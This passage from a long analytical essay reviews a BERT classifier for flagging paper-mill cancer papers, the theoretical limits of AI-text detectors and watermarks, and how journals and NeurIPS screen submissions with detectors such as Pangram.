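Even that range is too narrow. Twelve errors among 275 controls are compatible with a false positive rate of about 2.5% to 7.5%, and this uncertainty alone means the lower estimate could be between 3% and 9%. The correction also works only if the program makes mistakes on ordinary cancer papers as often as it did on the controls.

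The figures show that the false positive rate varies by country. The program flagged 177,907 papers from Chinese institutions and 83,338 from everywhere else, which is 3.9% of the papers from outside China. Based on the first test, it should have flagged 4.4% of those papers even if all of them were honest. It flagged just 2% of American papers, so its false positive rate for them can't be much above 2%. Because Chinese papers make up 68% of all flagged papers, the total depends mostly on how often the program flags an honest paper from China.

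### Is it biased against Chinese authors?

The program flagged 36% of cancer papers from China. If its false positive rate on those papers were 0.9%, as in the second test, about 40% of them would have come from mills. If the rate were 20%, the share would be about 23%, and if the rate were 36%, the share could be zero.

Neither test measured this rate well, because the controls included few ordinary Chinese papers. An honest study of a microRNA in stomach cancer from a provincial Chinese hospital resembles a mill paper much more than a Norwegian study or an article in *Cell* does. The program could have done well on the controls partly by learning to recognise subjects, countries and prestige.

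Scancar and colleagues recognise the risk and offer two main replies. First, false positives were rare, with only 39 among 3,375 controls. Second, 90% of the mill papers that the program missed had first authors in China, although Chinese papers made up only 47% of the test papers. They reason that a program prejudiced against Chinese authors would not miss so many of their papers.

The second reply is weaker than it looks. The program can miss only mill papers, which made up about half of the test sets. If around 5% of the controls were Chinese, as in the training set, then about 89% of the mill papers must have been Chinese for the overall share to be 47%. Chinese papers would then make up about 90% of the misses even if the program ignored nationality.

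The first test allows a rough estimate of the true rate. If the program flagged its Nordic and prestigious controls as rarely as it flagged those in the second test, they would account for one or two of the 12 errors. The other ten or so would have come from fewer than 90 Taiwanese and Chinese papers, a false positive rate of about 12%. At that rate, roughly 32% of Chinese cancer papers would be mill products. This is guesswork from a tiny sample, and Scancar and colleagues considered even the full 39 errors too few to show a pattern. But it suggests that the problem in China is real and that the program somewhat overestimates it.

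Other evidence also points to a real problem. Earlier studies that used different methods found many mill papers with Chinese authors, and the Chinese government has criticised some of the publishers with high shares of flagged papers. An author and the mill may also be in different countries. One Russian mill sold papers to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries. A direct test would be to check several hundred ordinary Chinese papers by hand, including their raw data, and count how many of the sound ones the program flags. Scancar and colleagues suggest a larger and more varied set of verified Chinese papers for future work.

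### Uncertain labels

The labels used to train the classifier may also be unreliable. The "paper mill" tag records how Retraction Watch's staff interpreted a publisher's notice, and some publishers investigate more carefully than others. The volunteers' lists are based on image manipulation, which also happens in ordinary laboratories. Some controls may be undetected mill papers.

Scancar and colleagues concede all this and conclude that the program probably detects the mills represented in its training data, not mills in general. The difference could be large, because a classifier trained on retractions learns only from the small fraction of bad papers that publishers have acted on. Of 712 problematic genetics papers that Byrne's group identified, 97% remained uncorrected, according to an article by researchers and journalists for GIJN, a network of investigative reporters.

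Wrong labels can bias the results in different directions. If some of the 39 false positives were actually mill papers, the program's specificity is higher than measured. If some of the retracted papers were honest papers that a publisher included in a mass retraction, the program has learned to flag similar honest papers. Wiley was the most common publisher in the retracted set, mainly because of the mass retractions at Hindawi.

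### Who cites the flagged papers

A follow-up study looked for evidence outside the text. Barnett, who co-wrote the BMJ study, and colleagues ran the same program on 33,159 papers from 20 high-impact cancer journals. In *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, a report for China Science Daily, 许 (2026) writes that the program flagged 4,085 of them (12.3%), including at least one in every journal except *Nature Cancer*. The flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the others, and they tended to cite other flagged papers. Barnett attributes this to mills selling citations along with authorship.

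In the same report, Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies provides data services to publishers, objected that BERT is known to produce false positives and that nobody knew how much they had affected the results. Barnett replied that some of the flagged papers may be genuine, but that this would not change the overall pattern across so many papers.

That is a good answer if the mistakes are random, since honest papers mixed in at random would make the flagged group look more normal. It is less convincing if the program flags some subjects more than others, because papers on the same subject cite each other anyway. However, Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) adds that the flagged papers had fewer readers and online visits despite their extra citations. A popular subject should bring more of both, so this pattern is harder to explain without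 some citation trading.

### Why the rise stopped after 2022

The number of flagged papers grew roughly exponentially from 1999 to 2022, then dipped in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible explanations: publishers and researchers had begun to act against paper mills, mills had moved to new templates after the rise of generative AI, or PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers.

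The listing delay is the easiest to test. The researchers downloaded PubMed in March 2025, so a fresh download would show whether PubMed has since added the missing papers. A delay would also reduce the number of flagged papers without changing their share of the literature, unless PubMed is slower to list the journals that mills prefer.

If publishers' actions caused the fall, it should be concentrated at the publishers that acted, especially Hindawi. Journals that kept the same procedures should show little improvement and might even get worse as mills moved to them. Submission records would also help, because they could show whether mills kept sending manuscripts to stricter journals and having them rejected.

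If paper mills switched to new templates, flags would fall while other signs of fabrication, such as wrong genetic sequences and impossible cell lines, stayed as common as before. Investigators could check the sequences and cell lines in a random sample of unflagged papers from 2023 and 2024 and compare the error rate with that of unflagged papers from 2019. Fabricated references would be a poorer guide because honest authors who trusted a chatbot can include one or two. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that 91% of the affected papers had only that many.

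Someone with access to the program could also test the new-template explanation in an afternoon. They could have a language model rewrite the 3,094 suspected mill abstracts from the second test, then measure how far the sensitivity falls below 87%. They should rewrite the controls too, because honest authors now also use language models, and their abstracts may differ from the genuine ones the program was trained on.

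The program seems to struggle with papers unlike its training examples. Papers from 2014 made up 12% of the mill papers it missed but only 3% of the test papers. Scancar and colleagues also suggest that it flagged few papers from before 2010 partly because the retracted papers it learned from were mostly newer. It could miss recent mill papers for a similar reason. Journals often take years to retract a paper, so a classifier trained on retractions will always be learning from older templates. I therefore think the dip is weak evidence that fabrication has declined.

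### In use at three journals

In a BMJ editorial on the study, *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026), Cristina Candal-Pedreira and Alberto Ruano-Ravina explain that mill papers are hard to detect partly because they are scattered across journals and people usually examine them one at a time. A program that compares each abstract with thousands of others addresses that difficulty. Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina call the study timely and necessary, but say only that large-scale detection "might be feasible" this way.

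Three journals from one major publisher have built the program into their submission systems. Editors see the result before peer review and combine it with other tools, and they never reject a manuscript because of the flag alone. The journals don't tell authors when a manuscript is flagged, in case mills use this to adapt their templates. For the same reason, Scancar and colleagues have not released the model or its code, though other researchers can ask for the list of flagged papers.

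This secrecy avoids the weakness of the public list of tortured phrases. But it also prevents outsiders from measuring the false positive rate on papers they choose, and an honest author whom the program flags cannot object. The journals could supply much of the missing evidence by recording what editors eventually conclude about each flagged manuscript and about a random sample of the rest. Scancar and colleagues collected no data during the pilot, so the pilot has not produced an error rate for ordinary submissions. QUT (2026), the Australian university where Barnett works, says the team plans to extend the program to other fields and retrain it as more mill papers are discovered.

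## The proof that detection must fail, and the replies to it

Retraining a detector helps only while machine text differs from human text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) presented a theorem that limits every detector's performance by how much the two kinds of text differ. They predicted that this difference will shrink as language models improve, until even the best possible detector does little better than guessing. The theorem is correct, so the dispute has been about the prediction and about how much text a detector gets to examine.

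### The limit on every detector

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) treats human and machine writing as two lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible text. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts. If a model's texts fall into some set 60% of the time, people's texts do so 10% of the time, and no other set has a larger gap, the TV is 0.5. The TV is 0 when the lotteries are identical and 1 when no text can come up in both.

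A detector also picks out a set of texts, namely the ones it flags. Machine texts fall into that set at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and human texts at its false positive rate. By definition, the gap between these two rates can't be larger than the TV, so

sensitivity ≤ false positive rate + TV.

This holds for any program that examines only the text, including programs that nobody has invented yet.

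Most detectors give a score and leave the user to choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more machine text but wrongly flags more human text. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

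The bound on sensitivity keeps the ROC curve below a line that starts at a height of TV on the left edge of the plot and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches the top. The area above this line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)² ÷ 2. Subtracting that from 1 gives the bound in Sadasivan and colleagues' paper:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.5, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. At a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. The table also shows the lowest possible error rate when half the texts are machine-written, which Schnell gives as (1 − TV) ÷ 2.

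| TV | Highest AUROC | Lowest error rate | Highest sensitivity at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 5.5% | 90% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.875, a journal that tolerated only 1% false positives would miss about half of the machine text. At a TV of 0.1, it would miss at least 89 of every 100 AI-written manuscripts.

### Will the two kinds of text converge?

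The theorem doesn't give the total variation distance between actual human and machine text. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) reports that Sadasivan and colleagues estimated it at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for 300-token passages from GPT-3 models, and lower for more capable models. At a distance of 0.4, a detector with a 1% false positive rate could catch at most 41% of machine text.

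Garland also explains why a low estimate of the TV is hard to trust. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of an even mixture of human and machine texts, the TV must be at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If it labels only 55% correctly, the TV may be small, or the classifier may just be bad.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three detectors on encyclopedia, news and product-review text, with machine passages from two small open models. The best detector was Binoculars, which compares the probabilities that two related language models give to a text. At 200 tokens, it caught 59% of the machine passages and wrongly flagged about 7% of the human ones. The TV for those passages was therefore at least 0.52, leaving aside sampling error.

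Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, expects the gap between human and machine text to close because training aims to match human text, though some features of current models prevent a perfect match. But that is the aim of only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of human writing. Later stages reward answers that people rate highly, so a better chatbot won't necessarily write more like a typical person. Juzek and Ward considered this later training a plausible reason for ChatGPT's overuse of "delve".

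In *Cat and Mouse*, McGlinchey and Barclay (2025) had successive versions of Gemini and GPT imitate classical detective fiction, then tested whether statistical classifiers could identify the imitations. When the version number rose by 0.5, Gemini's text became more deceptive but GPT's did not. McGlinchey and Barclay suggest that reliable detection may remain feasible even as models grow, since fairly simple classifiers do well with modest resources.

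One small version upgrade, tested in one genre, is weak evidence for a trend, and both companies have released much stronger models since. Real detectors can also perform well below the theoretical limit. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), classifiers that scored near the state of the art on benchmarks failed on subjects and models outside their training data. Even if the total variation distance between human and machine text stays large, developers will have to keep retraining their detectors.

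### Small differences add up

The total variation distance also depends on how much text the detector receives. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that two sources can be almost impossible to tell apart when the detector sees one sentence, but easy to tell apart when it sees several hundred.

Suppose that 60% of a model's sentences and 50% of a person's contain a comma, and that nothing else differs. The TV for one sentence is 0.1. In 100 sentences, the model will produce about 60 with a comma and the person about 50, so a detector that flags counts above 55 will be wrong about 16% of the time. In 400 sentences, the averages are 240 and 200, and a threshold of 220 lowers the error rate to about 2%.

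Chakraborty and colleagues proved a general version of this. If δ is the TV for a single sample, such as a sentence, and *A* is the target AUROC, then the number of samples that the best possible detector needs grows at least in proportion to

(1 ÷ δ²) × log(1 ÷ (1 − *A*)).

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the text needed. For an AUROC of 0.95, the expression comes to about 12 when δ is 0.5 and about 300 when δ is 0.1. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so these aren't sentence counts. But as long as δ is above zero, some amount of text will be enough.

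Schnell points out that Chakraborty and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the original theorem by Sadasivan and colleagues. The theorem describes what happens as human and machine text become more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues calculate how much text a detector needs to tell them apart when some difference remains.

Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments are less convincing than their mathematics. On news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, they estimated that the best detector's AUROC rises from 0.58 with single words to 0.97 with runs of six. But almost any run of six words is rare, so two collections of human writing would probably look nearly as separable. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. If its scores followed bell curves, a second independent passage would have raised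 the AUROC to only about 0.81, so something else probably contributed to the improvement.

### One manuscript or a mill's whole output

The comma example assumes that sentences are independent. Sentences in a real manuscript share a subject, an author and often a prompt, so each new one adds less information. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers this case. It shows that the length required for detection also grows with the size of each group of related sentences and with how strongly those sentences are related.

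Janga and Zhan provide a formula for how much correlation between tokens can increase the length of text a detector needs. One simulated detector would need about 160 tokens to reach 80% sensitivity at 1% false positives if the tokens were independent. With a moderate correlation between neighbouring tokens, it needs 298, which is still far shorter than a manuscript. Even a weaker real detector, which uses only the probability that GPT-2 gives to a text, would need about 1,100 tokens for 80% sensitivity at 5% false positives, though this figure is extrapolated from tests on passages of at most 200 tokens.

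The problem is more serious when dependence runs through the whole text. If an honest author puts commas in 60% of sentences, as the model does, this habit won't average out over a longer manuscript. With a threshold of 220 sentences containing commas out of 400, the detector would flag that author's papers about 98% of the time.

A 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell discusses, found something similar. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The essays that all seven flagged had unusually predictable wording. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 12%, so using AI made them look more human. More essays by the same writers would presumably have been just as predictable.

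Training a detector for one kind of text may reduce this problem. Schnell also describes detectors that Jiang and colleagues built for graduate admissions test essays. The detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. A journal might benefit similarly from a detector trained on manuscripts in its own field, at least until authors' writing or models' output changed.

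A mill's whole output would provide far more text than a single paper. Fifty papers on different subjects are closer to independent samples than 50 sentences from one paper, so an investigator could detect even slight patterns in the model's writing. But the investigator would first have to know which papers came from the same mill, and mills scatter their papers across journals. Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a Twitter account, whose posts are already grouped by source.

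Ghosal and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, ask when extra samples are available. An investigator can get more text from a suspected chatbot by prompting it again, but an editor with one manuscript has no equivalent option. Pooling papers also yields a verdict on the whole group, so an honest paper included by mistake would be flagged with the rest. If a mill reuses templates, its papers aren't independent samples, although the repetition is itself evidence.

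### Authors who write like a model

Chakraborty and colleagues think human variety helps detection, because the full range of human writing would be hard for a model to match. Garland draws the opposite conclusion, because some people in a varied population will write much like the model, and a detector can't identify them.

Suppose no honest author may face a false positive rate above 1%, and the author who writes most like the model has a TV distance of 0.05 from it. The simple bound then limits sensitivity to 6%. Now suppose 10% of authors are within 0.05 of the model and a detector has 80% sensitivity. The detector must then wrongly flag at least 75% of those authors' papers, or 7.5% of all honest papers. Garland was writing about students and chose these numbers for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones.

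A TV of 0.05 is more plausible for a short essay than for a full paper. In the comma example, if an author differed from the model by one percentage point, the TV between them would already be about 0.14 after 300 sentences.

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, proved that longer texts can in principle make detection reliable even though people write differently. Their proof allows each word to depend on a limited number of previous words, rather than assuming that words are independent. Under some further conditions, a detector's error rate approaches zero as the text gets longer, provided that no human writer matches the model exactly. But the detector in the proof needs a full description of how people write, which nobody has.

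### Edited and mixed text

Authors also edit what a model gives them. Li and colleagues calculated how much editing it takes to make detection impossible. Let *r* be the largest ratio of the model's probability for a word to that of the human writer closest to the model. Once edits replace a share of 1 − 1/*r* of the words, or half of them if *r* is 2, they can make the text statistically identical to that person's writing, and no detector works, however long the text is. With fewer edits, detection errors still approach zero as the text gets longer.

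This worst case assumes that every edit is ideally chosen, and measured losses are smaller. When Chakraborty and colleagues ran machine text through a paraphrasing program, the performance of one of OpenAI's detectors dropped by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer texts. Li and colleagues recovered some lost performance by limiting how far any single word can lower a text's score. When human text replaced a random 20% of the machine text, the limit raised the sensitivity of Binoculars by 27 percentage points at a target false positive rate of 5%.

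Even unedited machine text contains stock sentences that a person might have written. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, extended the sample-size theorem to account for them. If a share α of the text is human-like, the main term in the length required for detection grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − α)². Detection therefore takes about four times as many sentences when half the text is human-like, and about 100 times as many when 90% is. By the same arithmetic, a few model-written paragraphs in a long manuscript would be very hard to detect from an overall score.

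The right answer for such a manuscript is also unclear. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition of LLM-generated text. One published definition covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would include text with automatically corrected grammar. Detectors usually learn from a much narrower sample, the answers that models give to simple, direct prompts. People also edit model output and pick up its habits in their own writing. Geng and Poibeau conclude that a detector's score can serve as a reference but shouldn't decide a case.

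A detector that had to label Schnell's own article "human" or "AI" would give a misleading answer either way. GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures for the article and wrote parts of the early drafts. Schnell chose the problem, corrected the mathematics and rewrote most sections, then had another model edit some of the language.

The definition of "AI-written" also changes the theoretical limit. Suppose that it includes papers in which a model corrected only a few commas, and that these make up half of all AI-written papers. If they are indistinguishable from unassisted papers, the TV can't be more than 0.5. A detector with 1% false positives would then catch at most 51% of AI-written papers, even if the other half were obvious. Restricting the label to papers that a model wrote from scratch would raise the limit without improving the detector.

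### Watermarks

Model providers can make their models' text easier to identify by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that someone with a secret key can check. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses SynthID to watermark text from Gemini, and that Anthropic recently began watermarking text from new Claude models.

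A language model normally gives every possible next word a probability and then draws one at random. In the scheme that Blanchet and colleagues analyze, a program instead combines the secret key with the preceding few words to produce a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The model then chooses a word using both the numbers and the probabilities, favoring words with high numbers. The numbers behave like random ones, so each word still comes up as often as it would have without the watermark.

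Anyone with the key can recalculate the number for each word in a text. These numbers average about 0.5 in human writing and more in watermarked writing. Suppose the watermark raises the average to 0.6. A human text of 200 words would reach that average by chance less than one time in a million. If editing destroyed the pattern in half of the words, the average would fall to 0.55, which a human text of that length would reach about one time in 140.

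Watermarks don't violate the bound on detectors. Schnell describes them as changing the experiment, because the total variation distance can be close to 1 for someone with the key even if the words alone look human. Watermarks also largely resolve Garland's objection, since an honest author who writes like a model still scores about 0.5 on average. However, Sadasivan and colleagues showed that attackers can learn enough about some watermarks to get human text flagged as machine text, so a positive result is not quite proof.

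When a model is almost certain of the next word, the watermark key hardly affects the choice, so a formulaic methods section probably carries a weak signal. Heavy rewriting can remove most of that signal. In the simplest case that Blanchet and colleagues consider, detection is possible only if the number of surviving watermarked words grows faster than the square root of the text's length. For a 10,000-word paper, this suggests that well over 100 must survive, though the result is about very long texts and gives no exact number. Identifying which words came from the model is harder still, and Blanchet and colleagues proved that no method in the class they studied can reliably do this for every word.

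Openly downloadable models are a bigger gap, because whoever runs the model controls the random draw. Researchers have tried building the pattern into the model itself, but further training weakens it. In tests of *OpenMarkX* (2025) on a Llama model, sensitivity at 1% false positives was 54% after 300 further training steps and 17% after 1,500. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) warns that the loss can be greater on the specialist task the user trained the model for, which is what the user is likely to generate text for.

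A watermark check will miss papers from a mill that uses an unmarked model, and it may flag a paper by an honest author who had Gemini polish the English.

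## Commercial detectors at journals and conferences

Some journals and conferences screen submissions for AI-written text, usually with a commercial detector. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected 178 papers in 2026 largely because of their scores on a detector called Pangram. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that PNAS Nexus, a sister journal of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, lists Pangram as one of its tools for assessing submissions. Pangram's maker also works with PubShield, a manuscript-scanning platform, according to Columbia Journalism Review. These checks look for AI writing, which an honest author may also use, so a flag doesn't show that anyone fabricated the work.

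### The NeurIPS 2026 screening

NeurIPS screened its position paper track, which publishes arguments rather than experiments. The track required people to write the final text, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similarly small changes, and required authors to state how they had used it. NeurIPS (2026) explains that AI text is often polished but can differ from what the authors meant, so reviewers have to check it.

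Pangram splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability is above 0.75. A paper's AI score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags, so a paper can score 100% even if a model didn't write every word.

On the first run, 28% of the 969 submissions scored 100%. The organisers were surprised and looked for errors by running Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference with papers of a similar style held before ChatGPT came out. None scored 50% or higher. Zero in 159 is still compatible with a false positive rate of almost 2%, which would mean about 18 false positives among the 969 submissions. NeurIPS cites a rate of under 0.1% from earlier audits, which would mean at most one.

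A few AI-written sentences might also be enough to flag a whole window, so the organisers repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 43% to 13%. Smaller windows also make Pangram miss more AI-written text. The organisers had ChatGPT generate ten position papers. All ten scored 100% with the normal windows, but only seven scored 90% or more with the smaller ones.

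They then tested how Pangram handles permitted uses of AI. They had GPT-5.5 proofread, polish, rewrite or replace 100-word passages from ten of the FAccT papers. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permitted edits, but flagged those that the model had written or changed in substance. With only ten passages, zero flags is compatible with a true flag rate of one in four for permitted edits. But a paper was at risk only if Pangram flagged most of its windows, so occasional mistakes would rarely have been enough, unless something about an author's style triggered flags throughout the paper.

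The organisers rejected 77 papers for scoring at least 90%. They rejected another 79 that scored at least 80% and had a further warning sign, such as an author with another rejected paper. They also rejected 22 that scored at least 50% and whose authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing. These 178 papers were 18.4% of the total, and their authors had no normal right of appeal. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% and could avoid rejection if their authors provided a version history that showed the text before the AI edits, just after them and as submitted.

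A version history is better evidence than a score because it shows who contributed what. It would have helped an innocent author with a score of 95% just as much, and I think the organisers should have offered everyone the same chance to provide one.

PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* reports that one rejected researcher, who called Pangram uncalibrated, ran it on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. None of those scores would have led to rejection by itself, but 69% was enough if the author had denied using AI. The researcher did not conclude that the chairs had used AI. The scores would be serious evidence against Pangram if the papers were written before ChatGPT, but if they are recent, the chairs may have had some help from AI, which other venues often allow.

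### Editors who don't act

Other venues do much less. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes receiving three requests in two months to review papers that seemed largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose their use of AI, but in each case the disclosure was missing or incomplete. Munger complained to the editors, who said they would not act.

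Munger was confident that he could recognise AI writing without software. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested this ability in admissions officers at an American master's program, scoring their judgments against the verdicts of GPTZero, a commercial detector. The officers had an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. Experienced readers can often recognise AI writing, but not reliably enough to reject someone on that basis.

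### An experiment with 23 model versions

The NeurIPS tests used models available in spring 2026. Authors switch to new models as soon as they appear, and Nakajima and Mizuno measured how this affects detectors.

The study used 4,000 abstracts that PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT was released, with 1,000 each from the health, life, physical and social sciences. Every abstract was rewritten by 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026. Fourteen came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta. Each model first reduced the abstract to bullet points, then expanded them into a new abstract of up to 250 words. This produced almost 92,000 usable rewrites.

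Nakajima and Mizuno tried four free detectors, including Binoculars, and none caught more than 30% of any version's rewrites at a false positive rate of 1%. They therefore built their own by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model similar to the BERT model used in the cancer paper classifier. They trained each detector on about 3,200 human abstracts and the same number of rewrites, then set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate collection of human abstracts.

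Detectors trained and tested on the same version caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites, and 97.4% in the worst case.

A journal will rarely have such a detector when a new model comes out, so the researchers also trained detectors only on the same company's earlier versions. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, these still caught more than 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the first openly downloadable model in Meta's Muse family, compared with 99.2% for Meta's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick.

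A detector that nobody updates can miss nearly all rewrites by newer models. One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites from GPT-5 or any later version. But age alone doesn't explain this, because a detector trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later.

Detectors trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 also failed on older models, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. This matters to anyone checking published papers, because authors have used many different models to write them. But a detector trained on a late 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of about the same age. Evidently, models from different companies can write more alike than two generations of models from the same company.

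### Measuring how far vocabularies differ

Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that a detector that works on one version also works on others that favour the same words. To test this, they calculated how often each version used every word and compared these frequencies using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how different two distributions are.

Let *P* and *Q* be the word frequencies of two versions and *M* their average. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of *P* from *M* is

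*D*(*P* ‖ *M*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × log₂(*P*(*w*) ÷ *M*(*w*)),

where the sum runs over every word *w*. The JSD is the average of this quantity for the two versions:

JSD = ½ *D*(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q* ‖ *M*).

The JSD is 0 if the two versions use each word at the same rate and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose two models produce only the words "show" and "reveal". One uses "show" 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, so the average is 50% for each word. For both models, *D* is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19, so the JSD is also about 0.19. If the models used "show" 90% and 10% of the time, the JSD would be about 0.53.

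The researchers calculated the JSD for all 253 pairs of versions and compared it with how well a detector trained on one version of the pair caught text from the other, averaged over both directions. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that a larger difference in vocabulary always came with worse detection. It was still −0.80 after they adjusted for release dates, companies and the length of the rewrites. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that detectors trained on their predecessors failed to catch, were also the two whose vocabulary was furthest from any predecessor's.

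A second experiment supports the idea that vocabulary causes the failures, which the correlation alone doesn't prove. The researchers built a simpler detector that uses only which words occur in each sentence. When they trained it on past versions, it caught 4.4% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 1.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. The detectors seem to rely partly on something like a long list of marker words, and such words go out of date, as "delve" did.

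Journals could therefore use the JSD as an early warning. When a new model comes out, a journal could have it rewrite a sample of abstracts and compare the vocabulary with that of earlier models. A large JSD would be a reason to retest the detector before trusting it. A small JSD would be less conclusive, because the measure ignores word order and, unlike the total variation distance between whole texts, does not limit how well a detector can perform.

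### Many detectors or one

An institution that wants to cover every model could run all 23 detectors and flag an abstract if any one of them flags it. In the experiment, this caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. If the detectors' mistakes were independent, they would have flagged 1 − 0.99²³, or 20.6%, of the human abstracts. The actual rate was lower because different detectors often flagged the same human abstracts, which means that an author whose style triggers one detector is more likely than others to trigger another.

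The alternative is to train one detector on rewrites from all 23 versions. This pooled detector flagged 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of the rewrites, but it missed 33.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Each detector had the same number of training examples, so only about 140 of the pooled detector's examples came from Muse-Glimmer. When trained on every available rewrite, it still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's on average, and between 10.7% and 74.7% depending on how the researchers had randomly divided the papers.

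The choice is easier than these results suggest, because the two systems had very different false positive rates. When the researchers set a joint threshold for the 23 detectors, the detectors flagged 1.1% of human abstracts and missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. They missed about half as many rewrites as the pooled detector at nearly the same false positive rate. However, this approach would still require training another detector for every new model.

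### How Pangram did

Nakajima and Mizuno also sent 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites by each model to Pangram 3.3.2, the version that NeurIPS had used. Pangram flagged only one human abstract (0.02%). Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for rewrites by GPT-5 to 79.8% for those by Muse-Glimmer. The researchers counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram called it fully human-written, so an "AI-assisted" label counted as a detection.

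| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, separate thresholds | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, joint threshold | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 79.8% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pangram because the other detectors had trained on PNAS abstracts and on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram's maker released version 3.3.2 on May 18, 2026, before the August 9 date of Muse-Glimmer's files.

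Pangram (2026) described the same kind of delay when it released version 3.3 in May, acknowledging that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human in the preceding weeks. It reported that the new version was more than four times better at detecting text by Claude Opus 4.7. It also promised never to reduce misses by accepting more false accusations, which fits the pattern Nakajima and Mizuno found.

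Delay can't be the whole explanation, though. Pangram missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences, 33% in the life sciences, 31% in the physical sciences and 27% in the social sciences, or about 32% overall when weighted by the number of papers in each field. Only five of the 23 versions came out after Pangram 3.3.2. Even if Pangram had missed 80% of the rewrites by those five, it would still have missed about 19% of those by the other 18. Many of these misses are probably due to a threshold strict enough to flag only one human abstract in 5,000.

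An editor can therefore trust a flag from Pangram much more than a clean result. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 abstracts and models have rewritten 2,000 of them. At the rates in this experiment, Pangram would flag about 1,360 of the rewrites and two of the human abstracts. It would miss about 640 rewrites.

### Delayed or defeated?

The same-version results are evidence that machine text can still be distinguished from human text. No detector can catch 99.9% of rewrites at a false positive rate of 1% unless the total variation distance between the rewrites and human text is about 0.99 or more. Even for Muse-Glimmer, the distance must be at least 0.96. Over three years of new models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the rewrites did not become noticeably harder to detect for a detector that had seen examples. Detectors failed because they had not yet seen the new model's writing.

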